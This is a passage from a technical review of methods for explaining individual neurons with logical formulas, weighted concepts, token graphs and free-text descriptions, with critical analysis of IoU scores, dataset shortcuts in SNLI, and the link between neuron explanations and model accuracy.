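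| Range | Mean IoU, ResNet-18 | Default formulas, ResNet-18 | Default formulas, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

The high IoU in range 1 probably reflects the size of the masks. If a range covers a third of all pixels and a formula covers half of all pixels, random overlap gives an IoU of (1/6)/(1/3 + 1/2 − 1/6), or 0.25. The mean IoU over all five ranges is 0.15, compared with 0.08 for formulas fitted to the top 0.5% of activations, but La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the two lowest ranges raise this average. Range 5 is a fairer comparison. Its IoU of 0.09 is hardly better than 0.08, though its formulas cover 22% of the activations in the range, while the formulas fitted to the top 0.5% cover 15% of those activations.

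La Rosa and colleagues call activations with a default formula unspecialized. They suggest that the neuron either recognises nothing specific at that activation level or ignores the concepts there. The DenseNet-161 layer they examined has no ReLU, so its neurons can have negative outputs, and values near zero fall in the middle range. In that range, 95% of the neurons get a default formula. Unspecialized activations are therefore mainly those close to zero, not necessarily the lowest ones.

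The DenseNet figures also suggest that the usual threshold cannot capture part of the neuron's behaviour. Range 1 contains the most negative activations, and only 5% of its formulas are default ones. Strongly negative outputs seem to go with particular concepts about as often as strongly positive ones do.

A network can still use activations that have only a default formula. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time, the network changed its prediction in 9.7% of cases for range 1 and in 11.6% to 13.8% for the other four. Masking the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions. Range 1 probably covers far more positions than the top 0.5%, so each of its activations matters less, but their combined effect is similar.

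### Progressive specialization

In layers with ReLU, the formulas tend to become more specific as activation rises, a pattern La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization. Weak activations match general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and stronger ones match more complex objects. Unit 455 responds to streets at all activation levels, but in more specific settings as activation rises.

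They also noticed that the weaker activations surround the object that excites the neuron most. Bilinear upsampling could produce this pattern on its own. The enlarged map falls gradually from a grid value of 10 to a neighbouring value of 0, so a band of medium and weak activations forms around every strong response. If a neuron fired only on windows, the band would often lie on the walls around them, and the search might return "building" for a lower activation range. Comparing the labels only at the 49 original grid positions would show how much of the pattern remains without upsampling.

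Unit 368 matches windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% were polysemantic across the full range of activations. Mu and Andreas found 31% for the strongest activations. The other 15% of the neurons La Rosa and colleagues inspected fired for related concepts in every range.

La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. They must also have treated default formulas leniently, because 93% of neurons have one in Range 1. If "black OR blue OR grey" had counted as unrelated to the other labels, at most 7% of neurons could have passed. An unrelated label is also more likely to appear in five formulas than in one. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how many more meanings neurons have at weaker activations.

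### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng avoid ranges altogether. A linear explanation predicts a neuron's activation on an image *x* as a weighted sum:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1 | *x*) + w₂ × P(concept 2 | *x*) + …

P(concept | *x*) is the probability that the image contains the concept. The weights come from three steps:

1. Record how likely each concept is in each image. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture.
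2. Using 70% of the images, choose weights that minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Build a short explanation from the concepts with the highest weights. At each step, try the ten best that remain, keep the one that improves the prediction most, and fit the weights again. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if the improvement is too small.

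The explanation for neuron 136 in the last block of a ResNet-50 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng regard these as two distinct roles, but they may be connected, since ImageNet has a class for dog sleds. A formula fitted to the strongest activations would probably cover only snow. Neuron 140 responds to birds at all levels of activation, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

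A weighted sum shows how strongly each concept activates the neuron, which a yes/no mask can't, but it describes combinations of concepts less accurately than a formula does. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for red cars and 0 for everything else, and that red cars, other red things and other cars are equally common. The best weights are 1/3 for "red" and 1/3 for "car", so the sum predicts 2/3 for a red car and 1/3 for a red house or a blue car. The formula "car AND red" describes the neuron exactly. Linear explanations also reduce each activation map to its average, so they don't show where in the image the neuron fires.

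Oikarinen and Weng evaluate their explanations more strictly than is usual for formulas. They keep 20% of the images for testing and use a different SigLIP model to predict the activations, so that the explanation cannot benefit from the first model's mistakes. One test measures the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Another replaces the real activation in the network with the predicted one, much as Mu and Andreas hoped to do with formulas. Oikarinen and Weng report scores on the second test more than three times as high as those of earlier methods that give each neuron a single description, including Network Dissection.

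### Relations and hierarchies

All these methods still depend on a list of concepts. According to the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), Network Dissection makes the strong assumption that a comprehensive list is available, with labelled images for each concept. Formulas rely on the same assumption, which is why the vertical-rails neuron was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

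Combining the existing labels in new ways can fill some gaps. According to La Rosa and Gilpin, *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas* (Harth, 2022) added operators for relative position. Such an operator could describe a neuron that fires on lamps only when they hang above a table. AND can't express this, because the lamp's pixels and the table's pixels don't overlap.

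Harth also changed the score in order to reduce the number of scene labels in the formulas. As La Rosa and colleagues explain it, the new score subtracts the hits that would occur by chance:

score = (hits − r × expected hits) / union

In each image, the expected number of hits is the neuron's pixel count times the concept's pixel count, divided by the total number of pixels in the image. The constant r sets the strength of the correction.

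Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of the 1,000 pixels in a picture of a kitchen. "Kitchen" covers the whole picture, so its hits and expected hits are both 100, and with r = 1 its score is 0. "Table" covers 200 pixels and has 80 hits. Its expected hits are 100 × 200/1,000 = 20, so its score is (80 − 20)/220, or 0.27. The ordinary IoU would be 0.1 for "kitchen" and 0.36 for "table".

The correction favours labels that identify where in the picture the neuron fires. But when r = 1, a scene label on its own cannot score above zero, even if the neuron fires only on that type of scene. With a smaller r, such labels can still be chosen.

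Massidda and Bacciu (2023), in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used an ontology, a hierarchy of concepts, to infer general labels from specific ones. If somebody has outlined a cat, the ontology also labels those pixels "animal". The mask of a general concept is then the union of the masks of the more specific concepts under it, which OR could already produce. General labels make formulas shorter and easier to read. For example, the single label "sports ground" could replace most of the eight labels in the formula for unit 106.

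An ontology can only generalize from specific labels. It can't divide "bird" into species that nobody labelled, and it doesn't help with concepts that share a visual feature but not a category. Cradles, buses and fire escapes all have rails, but a hierarchy based on meaning wouldn't normally group them under "vertical rails".

### Letting the user choose the concepts

The open-vocabulary method of La Rosa and Gilpin, from November 2025, removes the need for human outlines. It uses an open-vocabulary segmentation model, a network that takes a picture and a list of words and assigns one of the words to every pixel. The procedure has four steps:

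1. The user lists the concepts of interest. They can go into separate lists for different levels of detail, such as objects, parts and colours, but no concept may appear in two lists.
2. The segmentation model processes every image once for each list and draws the masks.
3. The program sorts the neuron's activations into five ranges and runs the guided beam search on the masks, with up to three concepts per formula.
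4. The user looks at the formulas and can add or remove concepts. The segmentation model then redraws the masks for the lists that changed, and the search runs again.

Within one list, each pixel gets exactly one word, so the masks never overlap. "Car AND red" can therefore be true only if "car" and "red" are in different lists. A user who puts everything in one list effectively gets formulas that use only OR.

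In one example of refinement, neuron 1 of the ResNet-18 seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. ADE20K has no label for either, and its closest label was for trade and brand names. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the formula changed and its IoU rose from 0.093. The search rejects any new concept that fits worse than the old ones, so a user can't force a favourite concept into the formula. But this also makes some rise in IoU likely, whether or not the user has understood the neuron. A better test would use images that the user had not seen when choosing the new concepts.

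### Comparison with human annotation

La Rosa and Gilpin first tested whether machine-drawn masks make the explanations worse. They used the validation images of ADE20K, which have human-drawn outlines, and gave the segmentation model the same 150 concepts. They also tested a model with a fixed vocabulary, trained on COCO, another collection of annotated photographs. The table shows the mean IoU for the 512 neurons of the ResNet-18.

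| Range | Human masks | Fixed vocabulary | Open vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

(The paper's main table gives 0.130 for the open vocabulary in range 3, but this repeats the row above by mistake. The appendix has 0.105.)

The differences are small, and the open vocabulary does better than human masks in the three highest ranges. The result for the strongest activations depends on the segmentation model. Five open-vocabulary models scored between 0.064 and 0.082, and four of them beat the human masks.

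Formulas with similar scores can contain different concepts. The two sets of explanations share 86% of their concepts in range 1 but only 56% in range 5, where the formulas are most informative. Some disagreements are harmless, as when one method returns "CD player" and the other "video player" for what is probably the same object. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute 12% of all concepts to such differences in the level of detail or in how the labels were applied. Another 19% have little or no tendency to appear in the same images as their counterparts, so these disagreements reflect real differences between the explanations.

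They repeated the comparison on 50 neurons with six other sets of annotations. The table shows the IoU for the strongest activations.

| Probing dataset | Human masks | Open vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K with 847 concepts | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| Pascal-Context | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Cityscapes | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| VOC2012 | 0.077 | 0.051 |

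VOC2012 is the clear exception. Its annotators outlined only 20 kinds of object and left the rest of each picture as background, but the segmentation model has to give every pixel a word from the list, so it may label a wall as a sofa or a train. The other four open-vocabulary models also scored well below the human masks, at 0.051 to 0.058. The fixed-vocabulary model, which uses its own list from COCO, reached 0.084. This suggests that the low scores came from the short list rather than from machine segmentation itself.

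### Neurons in a bird classifier

The method is mainly meant to explain networks for which no suitable outlines exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested it on the 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on CUB, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species. They listed species, colours, shapes, body parts and combinations such as "blue bird's wing", and added the ADE20K concepts to cover the background.

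For the strongest activations, the open vocabulary reached an IoU of 0.077, while the fixed vocabulary reached only 0.029. The fixed vocabulary's formulas mostly contained the broad labels "bird" or "animal". They covered 67% of the strong activations (activation coverage), but only 3% of the area they covered was strongly activated (detection accuracy). In the lowest activation range, the fixed vocabulary did better, with an IoU of 0.388 compared with 0.357, because broad concepts suit broad activations.

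Using human masks required showing the bird classifier ADE20K pictures, on which it scored 0.052. Some neurons matched "pool table" or "car", with IoUs of 0.328 and 0.22. These scores are high, but the labels explain little about how the network distinguishes birds, because its training pictures contain no pool tables. A probing dataset therefore needs to have the right labels and resemble the network's normal inputs.

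### The user study

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 workers online, all experienced in AI evaluation tasks, to rate explanations of the strongest activations. Participants saw pictures with only the neuron's active regions visible. They rated how many of an explanation's concepts were aligned (visible in the active regions), precise (at the right level of detail) and relevant (useful for the network's task), on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The analysis excludes three participants who finished too quickly.

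| Network and masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human (ADE20K pictures) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene classifier, the open vocabulary and human masks did not differ significantly. For the bird classifier, the open vocabulary scored much higher for relevance (p < 0.001) but lower for alignment than the fixed vocabulary. A single-concept explanation such as "bird" can only be entirely right or entirely wrong, and "bird" is visibly true of any picture of a bird. Participants tended to rate such explanations generously, even when the active region showed only a head or a wing.

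Another weakness of the study is that it tested the three methods on different neurons, about 20 per method for each network. If one group of neurons happened to be easier to describe, its method would have had an advantage. This is unlikely to explain the gap in relevance for birds, because the gap is so large, but it could easily explain the small differences for scenes.

### Errors in the segmentation model

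Labels and formulas had the advantage over free-text descriptions of needing no second opaque network. The open-vocabulary method loses this advantage because it relies on a segmentation model. In ADE20K, for example, that model often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. If a neuron fires on such tanks, the search can return "arcade machine" with a high IoU, and the score does not reveal the mistake.

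IoU measures how well a mask matches the neuron's firing, so a wrong mask can score higher than a correct one. For example, if the segmentation model and the network under study both confuse two objects that look alike, a mask containing that confusion would fit the neuron better than a human outline. The slightly higher scores on ADE20K are therefore not evidence that the machine-drawn masks are more accurate.

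The choice of words adds further risks. If the list has no word for something in the picture, the segmentation model labels it with a wrong one. If the list has both "cat" and "animal", two words are correct for a cat, and which one the model uses depends on its training. Adding a concept can also change the masks of unrelated concepts, because the model assigns each pixel to only one word in the list. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend separate lists for separate levels of detail, and catch-all words such as "background" and "other", whose masks the search ignores. How well these catch-all words work depends on how the segmentation model was trained.

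Many of the concepts missing from Broden are visual patterns, but these models still work mainly for objects and materials. Most of them learn from fixed phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of an object, and La Rosa and Gilpin found that changing the phrases made the masks worse. A user can now type "vertical rails", which no annotator had to outline in advance, but the model may not be able to find them.

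The errors are easiest to spot in the images. La Rosa and Gilpin found the mislabelled tanks by looking at images that matched the explanation. Another useful check would be to run several segmentation models on the same neuron. A formula that all five models produced would be more credible than one that only a single model produced, though this check would miss errors common to all five. The published comparison gives only average scores for the five models, which could be similar even if the formulas differed.

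## What do formulas show about neurons in language models?

A text probing dataset doesn't need outlines, because a program can check exactly whether a sentence contains a given word. Mu and Andreas used this in their second experiment, on natural language inference (NLI). An NLI system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man plays guitar on a stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The man is asleep" and is neutral towards "The man is famous".

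The network they examined was a small one, trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 sentence pairs. It works in four steps:

1. A BiLSTM turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a running memory after each. A BiLSTM combines a reading from left to right with one from right to left.
2. The network joins the two lists with their product and their difference, which makes 2,048 numbers.
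3. Two layers of 1,024 neurons each, with ReLU, process these numbers.
4. A final layer computes a score for each of the three answers as a weighted sum of the 1,024 neurons before it.

Mu and Andreas explained the neurons in the second of the two layers. Each neuron produces a single number per sentence pair, so there is no activation map. The probing dataset is the 10,000 pairs in SNLI's validation set, and they computed IoU over pairs instead of pixels.

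### Concepts made from words

Most of the atomic concepts are based on the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, such as "singular noun" or "adjective". Each word or part of speech gives two concepts, one for the premise and one for the hypothesis. Four more concepts mark pairs whose sentences overlap by more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, where overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both sentences divided by the number that appear in either.

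Besides AND, OR and NOT, the search can use an operator called NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with an OR of the five words closest to it in meaning. For example, "NEIGHBORS(couch)" is true if any of the five words closest to "couch" appears. Closeness is measured using GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Words with opposite meanings also tend to occur in similar contexts, so the operator can group words that a neuron treats differently.

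A neuron counts as firing when its output is above zero. ReLU makes zero a natural boundary between on and off, so Mu and Andreas didn't need the top-0.5% threshold from the image experiment. They analysed only neurons that fire on at least 500 pairs (5%), because many in this network rarely fire.

The mean IoU rises with formula length, as it does for images, but it keeps rising past length 30. This may be partly because a neuron that responds to a broad topic needs a long list of words to describe it. Some of the rise could also be due to chance, as with rare scene labels, since there are over 4,000 concepts and only 10,000 pairs.

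### Four neurons

The table shows formulas of up to five concepts for four neurons. P marks a word in the premise and H a word in the hypothesis. The last three columns give the neuron's weight for each answer.

| Unit | Formula | IoU | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | (((P:man AND NOT H:man) OR H:eating) AND NOT P:woman) OR H:dancing | 0.123 | −0.046 | −0.021 | 0.040 |
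| 15 | (H:eating OR H:sitting OR H:sleeping OR H:sits) AND NOT P:sits | 0.239 | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
| 99 | (overlap above 75% AND NOT H:adjective AND NOT P:people) OR P:basket OR P:tv | 0.118 | 0.043 | −0.029 | −0.021 |
| 473 | (P:singular noun OR P:plural noun) AND NOT H:sleeping AND NOT H:alone AND NOT H:nobody | 0.586 | 0.020 | 0.016 | −0.050 |

These small weights can have a large effect because the network multiplies them by activations of around 30 for the pairs that activate these neurons strongly. At an activation of 30, unit 15 raises the score for contradiction by 2.6 and lowers the score for entailment by 2.5. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and this combined change of 5.1 multiplies the odds of contradiction against entailment by about 160, though other neurons can outweigh it.

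Unit 870 fires when the premise mentions a man and the hypothesis doesn't, and it favours contradiction. Mu and Andreas call it gender-sensitive. The formula is only a rough fit, since it also includes eating and dancing, which have nothing to do with gender. It also fails to cover one of their two example pairs, where the premise is about "a guy", the hypothesis is about a woman, and neither contains the word "man". The neuron seems to respond to a change of gender more generally. "NEIGHBORS(man)" might have covered "guy", but it would probably have covered "woman" as well.

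Unit 99 fires when the two sentences share most of their words, and it makes the model more likely to predict entailment. Here too, an example pair doesn't satisfy the formula, because "A woman in a light blue jacket is riding a bike" and "A women in a jacket riding a bike" share only about half their words. The neuron probably responds to lower overlap too, at least in some pairs.

### Shortcuts in the training data

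These formulas match known flaws in SNLI. Crowd workers wrote its hypotheses following instructions, some of which asked for a sentence that was false of the photo described in the premise. An easy way to write a false sentence is to claim that the person in the photo is asleep. Words in the hypothesis can therefore reveal the answer even to a system that ignores the premise.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word goes with an answer:

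PMI = log( P(word and answer) / (P(word) × P(answer)) )

If a third of all pairs are contradictions, but four fifths of the pairs whose hypothesis contains a certain word are, that word's PMI with contradiction is log(0.8/0.333), or log 2.4. Mu and Andreas cite a 2018 study by Gururangan and colleagues in which "sleeping" and "nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. The formula for unit 15 contains "sleeping", and another neuron's formula contains "nobody". Unit 99 corresponds to a different shortcut, treating high word overlap as a sign of entailment, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen described in 2019.

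In their appendix, Mu and Andreas list 25 further neurons, taken in order from those that fire reliably. Several fit the same pattern. Unit 302 responds to "for", "to", "home", "after" or "their" in the hypothesis and favours neutral. In one example, the premise describes a toddler walking along a path, and the hypothesis adds that he is walking to his mom. But some neurons that respond to overlap don't favour entailment. The formula for unit 257 combines high overlap with a preposition, and the neuron favours neutral. In one of its examples, the two sentences are nearly identical, but a store in the first becomes a pharmacy in the second.

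Mu and Andreas conclude that individual neurons have learned the shortcuts. The formulas alone don't prove this, because a hypothesis with "sleeping" in it often contradicts its premise, so a neuron that detected real contradictions would fire on many of the same pairs. Separating the two explanations requires sentences in which the word appears without a contradiction; Mu and Andreas wrote some by hand.

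### A high IoU from a common concept

Unit 473 has by far the highest IoU of the four, but Mu and Andreas label it "unclear". The premises describe photographs and nearly all contain a noun, so the formula is true of almost every pair, except a few with "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the hypothesis.

If a formula is true of every pair, its IoU equals the share of pairs on which the neuron fires. Suppose the formula for unit 473 is true of 95% of pairs. A neuron that fired at random on 60% of pairs would overlap with the formula on 57%. The IoU would be 0.57/(0.60 + 0.95 − 0.57), or 0.58, so the whole score could come from how often the neuron fires.

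This could not happen with images, where the threshold keeps a random neuron's IoU at 0.005 or below. In the NLI network, a neuron's chance IoU depends on how often it fires, so its actual IoU is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level. "Singular noun in the premise" is also the most common single label in the layer, with 17 neurons. At least eight of the neurons in the appendix have an IoU above 0.3, and their formulas rely on a common part of speech or a full stop.

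The exclusions may be the informative part of the formula. At an IoU just below 0.586, excluding a word raises the score only if the neuron fires on fewer than about 37% of the pairs this removes. If the formula covers 95% of pairs, the neuron must fire on at least 56% of all pairs to reach this IoU. It therefore fires unusually rarely when the hypothesis contains the excluded words, and its only sizeable weight is against contradiction. Unit 473 may simply switch off at signs of contradiction. Subtracting the chance level from the IoU, as Harth's corrected score does for images, would make such cases easier to spot.

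### Token graphs for transformer neurons

Current language models are transformers, not BiLSTMs. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The term "neurons" usually refers to those in the feed-forward part. Each neuron gives one value per token, which is a word or a piece of one. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that superposition keeps most neurons from matching a clear concept.

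No known published work applies the 2020 formula search to a current large language model. Kopf and colleagues describe the method as mainly suited to convolutional neurons, and the open-vocabulary search that La Rosa and Gilpin published in 2025 also explains image networks. The method could be applied to text, with tokens in place of pixels, but someone would have to label the tokens with concepts richer than words and parts of speech.

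Other researchers have built structured descriptions in different ways. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, described all 18,432 feed-forward neurons of a six-layer transformer. For each neuron, they started from ten of the text excerpts that excite it most:

1. Find the token with the highest activation and cut the text before it to the shortest stretch that keeps at least half of that activation.
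2. Replace each remaining earlier token with a blank and measure how far the activation falls. Tokens that cause a large drop are important context.
3. Use a second language model, DistilBERT, to suggest substitutes for the important tokens, and keep those that still excite the neuron.
4. Merge the results into a graph in which each path leads from context tokens to the token on which the neuron fires.

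Each path in a graph works like an AND of tokens in a fixed order, and the graph is an OR of its paths. The graph of a polysemantic neuron often has separate pieces. One graph has three, for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase. The graphs have no NOT, so they can't show what stops a neuron from firing.

Foote and colleagues tested the graphs on ten other excerpts per neuron. They measured F1, which combines precision (the earlier "detection accuracy") and recall ("activation coverage"):

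F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a single neuron, F1 always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU, but its values are higher. The graphs' mean F1 fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A table of tokens that had made the neuron fire scored 0.53 and 0.27 in the same layers. The graphs are therefore better than the token table throughout, but they describe later neurons poorly. Foote and colleagues attribute this to later neurons responding to more abstract concepts, which many different tokens can express. The test was fairly easy, because all the excerpts came from the top of the neuron's activation range and the model had an activation function designed to make neurons less polysemantic.

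### Rules for sparse-autoencoder features

Much recent work has moved from neurons to features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of many fixed directions, with only a few active at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope that features are less polysemantic than neurons.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules for such features in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They studied the attention part. At each position, an attention head gives every position up to that point a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sums the information from those positions accordingly. From the network's own weights, Friedman and colleagues calculated which pairs of earlier and current tokens activate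 a feature. They found three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates the feature when one token follows another at any distance, as in "If … then".
- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a certain token is present.
- A counting rule makes the feature depend on how often a token appears. One feature responds more strongly when "games" occurs several times.

A feature's description is a set of skip-gram rules joined by OR, and an absence rule adds an AND NOT. For example, one feature fires at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", but "twitter" in the text suppresses it. The "twitter" token draws attention away from "://" and also lowers the feature's activation. The 2020 formulas can't express counting rules because they record only whether a word is present.

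The evidence for exclusions is stronger here than in the image formulas. Friedman and colleagues inserted suppressing tokens into texts that matched a skip-gram rule in the first layer, and average activation fell further with each copy. Someone reading only the texts that activate a feature most would rarely discover such a rule, because those texts usually lack the suppressing token. It is less clear how common absence rules are, because the paper gives the share of features that have them as over a fourth in one place, over a third in another and a majority in another.

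According to Friedman and colleagues, around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. But a list of 100 rules is hard to understand, and their test was lenient. Half the texts were the ones that activated the feature most strongly, and the other half didn't activate it at all, so a rule that matched every text would have had an F1 of 0.67. As with Neuron to Graph, the descriptions get worse in later layers.

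*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, starting from one human concept and looking for several autoencoder neurons whose AND matches it. If one neuron fires on tigers and cars and another on tigers and zebras, both fire together only on tigers. The paper also proves a limit on this method. A ReLU neuron of this type fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several fire together has no dents or holes. If a non-tiger lies between tigers in the space of activations, no AND of such neurons can include all the tigers and exclude the non-tiger.

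### Free-text explanations

The main alternative to formulas is to have a language model write the explanation. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and they scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Only 0.6% of the neurons reached that score. They used one set of sentences containing things that fit the description and another containing text on which the neuron fires. The descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. One neuron with the description "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

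The original score missed these errors because it used only ten text excerpts per neuron, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. For example, a description might list the years 2000 and 2001 when the neuron fires only on "2000". Five random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the score would miss the mistake. The problem comes more from the choice of excerpts than from correlation itself, which performed best among the scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

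In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the network uses the neurons as described. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better. But no single neuron changed the model's answers in any task tested, so a perfect formula for one neuron would probably have failed this test too.

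Huang and colleagues' objection to vague wording applies to free text but not to formulas. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and more than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". They therefore suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. A formula such as "P:man AND NOT H:man" has one meaning, and a program can check it on any sentence pair. Foote and colleagues add that structured descriptions are easy to search and compare, and they found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same graph.

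Free text can name a concept that nobody has labelled. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses free text and gives each feature several descriptions, which work like concepts joined by OR, but it has no equivalent of AND NOT. For one feature in GPT-2 XL, the descriptions cover quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. PRISM scores how well each description matches the feature's activations and how much the descriptions differ from one another.

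The published scores don't show which kind of description is more accurate, because they come from different tests. Foote and colleagues tested every neuron of a small model on excerpts that strongly excite it, whereas Huang and colleagues tested the best-described neurons of a larger model on sentences designed to expose errors. A fair comparison would test both kinds of description on the same neurons and the same unseen texts, including texts that contain words a formula excludes with NOT.

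## Is the model more accurate when well-explained neurons are active?

A formula can fit a neuron well even if the neuron does nothing to help the model get the right answer. Mu and Andreas looked for a connection by measuring how well the whole model performs on the inputs where a given neuron fires:

accuracy for a neuron = (inputs where it fires and the model is right) / (inputs where it fires)

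They then correlated this accuracy with the IoU of the neuron's formula, across all the neurons they analysed.

| Task | Formula length | Correlation *r* | *p* | With longer formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene recognition | up to 10 | 0.31 | below 10^-13 | the correlation gets stronger |
| NLI | up to 3 | −0.60 | below 10^-8 | the correlation gets weaker |

The scene classifier is more accurate when well-explained neurons fire, but the NLI model is less accurate. IoU accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy for scenes and 36% for NLI (*r*²).

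The NLI result is based on only about 80 neurons, judging by its correlation of −0.60 and p-value near 10^-8. Most of the layer's 1,024 neurons fire too rarely to be included. The 95% interval for the NLI correlation *r* runs from about −0.72 to −0.44, compared with 0.23 to 0.39 for the 512 scene neurons. Both calculations treat the neurons as independent, but some do nearly the same thing, so the true uncertainty is larger.

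### Useful concepts and shortcuts

Mu and Andreas attribute the opposite signs to the concepts available in each task. Annotators labelled the things they considered relevant to a scene, so a neuron that matches their labels probably detects something useful for recognising scenes. The NLI concepts are words, parts of speech and word overlap, which are too simple to determine whether one sentence follows from another. If a short rule about words describes a neuron well, the model is probably using that neuron as a shortcut, and it should make more mistakes when the neuron fires.

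The effect of formula length fits this account. Unit 106 usefully detects sports grounds, but its single label "bullring" gets a low IoU. A longer formula raises the score, so IoU becomes a better guide to whether a scene neuron detects something relevant. In NLI, a short formula can score well only if the neuron follows a simple rule. Longer formulas also fit more complicated neurons, so a high IoU no longer picks out only the neurons that use shortcuts. Mu and Andreas conclude that the relation between interpretable neurons and accuracy depends on the concepts in the search.

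The NLI half of this account has a problem, because the shortcuts usually work on SNLI. Crowd workers wrote the validation pairs in the same way as the training pairs, so "sleeping" signals contradiction in both. If 80% of the pairs with a certain word are contradictions, a model that always answers "contradiction" for them is right 80% of the time. This makes the model's accuracy when the neuron is active lower than for other neurons only if the model does better than 80% elsewhere. A more direct test would use pairs in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

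### Easy classes and frequent firing

Some scenes are easier to recognise than others, and this alone could produce the positive correlation. "Corridor" and "airport terminal" are labels in the probing dataset and also classes that the network learned to predict. Suppose the network recognises 90% of airport terminals because they look distinctive. A neuron that fires on them can have a high IoU, and the network's accuracy when it fires will be about 90%. If corridors are easy to confuse with other places, a corridor neuron will fire on some of those places too, and both its IoU and the network's accuracy when it fires will be lower. The two neurons would fit the correlation even if removing them changed no predictions. Comparing images of the same class with and without the neuron firing would remove this effect, but Mu and Andreas don't report such a comparison.

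Differences in how often neurons fire are a bigger problem in NLI. If a neuron fires on a share *f* of all pairs, then

overall accuracy = *f* × (accuracy when it fires) + (1 − *f*) × (accuracy when it is silent)

Suppose the model is right on 80% of all pairs. When a neuron that fires on 90% of them is active, the model's accuracy must be between 78% and 89%, but when a neuron that fires on 5% is active, it can be anything from 0% to 100%. The model's accuracy is therefore close to its average when neurons that fire often are active, and these neurons also tend to have a high IoU by chance, as unit 473 seems to. If the rarer neurons fire mostly on clear-cut pairs, where the model does better than average, the correlation will be negative whether or not the well-explained neurons are shortcuts. Recomputing the correlation among neurons with similar firing rates would test this.

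The problem is milder for the scene classifier. Its threshold gives every neuron the same number of active positions, but these can be concentrated in a few images or spread over thousands.

### Does detection accuracy predict model accuracy better?

Makinwa and colleagues compared IoU with detection accuracy, which they count by image. They took the images in which a neuron fires and the images that contain its explanation, and measured the ResNet-18's accuracy on the intersection and the union of these sets. The table shows the correlations for the intersection.

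| Explanation | Model accuracy and IoU | Model accuracy and detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Formula of up to three concepts | 0.12 | 0.49 |
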